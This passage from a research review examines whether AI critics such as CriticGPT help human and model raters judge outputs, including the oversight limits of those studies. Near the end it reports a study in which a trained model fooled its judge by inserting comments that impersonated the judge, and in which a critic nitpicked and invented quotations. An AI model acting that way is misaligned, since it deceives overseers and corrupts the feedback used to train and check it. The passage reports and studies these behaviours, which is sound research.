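McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT, without search, to recheck ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

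These figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding bad answers. The 24% covers only the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The paper doesn't report how many answers the critic flagged, and the comparison depends on that number:

| Share of answers flagged | Bad answers found, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
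| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |

If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, people would have found as many bad ones as second raters did without critiques. The critic would still have saved work, since people would have had to reread only the flagged answers.

Some reviewers may also have accepted a plausible but false complaint, and the answers contained no planted errors to check them against. A cleaner test would show the critique to a random half of the people reviewing the flagged answers and have experts separately determine which answers are bad.

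### Choosing the correct program

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues could check people's verdicts against the truth, and the critiques did not significantly help. The researchers used hard, competition-style programming problems, which come with test suites. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the passing program and could not run the code. Some raters also saw one critique of each program.

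Raters with critiques did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so a good critic could have improved it a lot.

McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was an imbalance in computation. They had to sample many programs to find correct solutions to problems this hard, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each program, and it couldn't spot the bugs. They did little to test whether more computation for the critic would have helped. The critic was also an early version without search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

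A later study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), supports this explanation using language models instead of human judges. A strong model solved competition problems and logic puzzles, then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic than without it.

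In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge and didn't help. The judges also checked solutions themselves much less often once they had a critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the competition experiment, where the critic couldn't find the bugs that people needed to know about.

### Rater accuracy in newer studies

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how accurately people judge with AI help, but none reports training a critic on people's rankings of critiques.

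Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They compared nine forms of help from an AI fact-checker with no help, and focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it judged correctly but worse on those it got wrong, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

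The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, raters from the same pool had become more accurate without help, and the evidence no longer made a difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate than raters working alone.

A critique is usually closer to reasoning and a verdict than to evidence. These results suggest that a critic could help raters more by giving them something to check, such as a short test that exposes the shared list in the list function.

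Wen and colleagues, whose participants had judged each other's exam answers, also had them judge answers and critiques by Qwen2.5 models on harder questions. The table shows the share of questions that people then answered correctly:

| What people saw | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | English, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% |
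| Two model answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| Two answers and two critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% |
| The same, plus two critiques of the critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the answers. The critiques added one to three percentage points in mathematics and eight in English, and adding a further layer of critiques lowered accuracy each time. Based on the percentages, each cell appears to contain about 64 judgements, so a single judgement changes accuracy by one or two points. The critics were also general-purpose models without special training.

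People may judge claims more accurately after hearing both sides than after hearing one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single model argued for one claim and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

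A critique is also one-sided, since nobody defends the answer. But the single model in that experiment had to argue for false claims as well as true ones, while a good critic should object only when something is wrong. Debate isn't reliably better either. Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing fact-checks of each sentence, and accuracy did not improve.

### The missing test of the final model

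Better ratings are supposed to lead to a better assistant. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one model on ratings from people with a critic and another on ratings from people without one, then compare the code the two models write. This was too expensive, as was a similar comparison of search settings, so they assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model. None of the other studies of human raters described here ran the test either.

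The assumption could fail, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge, because a critic may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones. Suppose raters working alone wrongly reject 10% of correct programs, for reasons unrelated to one another. With a critic, they wrongly reject only 5%, but always because the program imports `pycryptodome` under the name `Crypto`. The ratings are more accurate, yet a model trained on them will learn to avoid a harmless import. The mistakes raters made alone would have affected the model less because they follow no pattern.

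Experiments with language models as judges also suggest that a judge's accuracy does not reliably predict training results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a format that led to better-trained models did not consistently make the judges more accurate. Models also generally trained best when the judge gave its verdict before writing a critique, possibly because a weak judge's mistaken critique can sway its verdict when written first.

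*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to the missing test. It trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model, which judged whether each answer was correct. The judge received only the solution in one version, and both the solution and a critique in the other. The same model that was learning to solve the problems also wrote the critiques, and as critic it earned more reward the less often the judge accepted the solution.

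The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. As training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but fell without it. The model trained without the critic learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge.

The critic also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solutions it was criticizing.

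This result is encouraging for critics in general, but it doesn't settle the question for CriticGPT. The judge was a model, the problems had checkable answers, and the critic learned by trying to defeat solutions rather than from people's rankings of critiques. The critic also kept learning alongside the model it criticised. In preliminary trials with fixed critics, the trained model did no better than without a critic. A developer who used a finished critic like CriticGPT to help raters would also be relying on a fixed critic, unless they kept updating it as the assistant changed.
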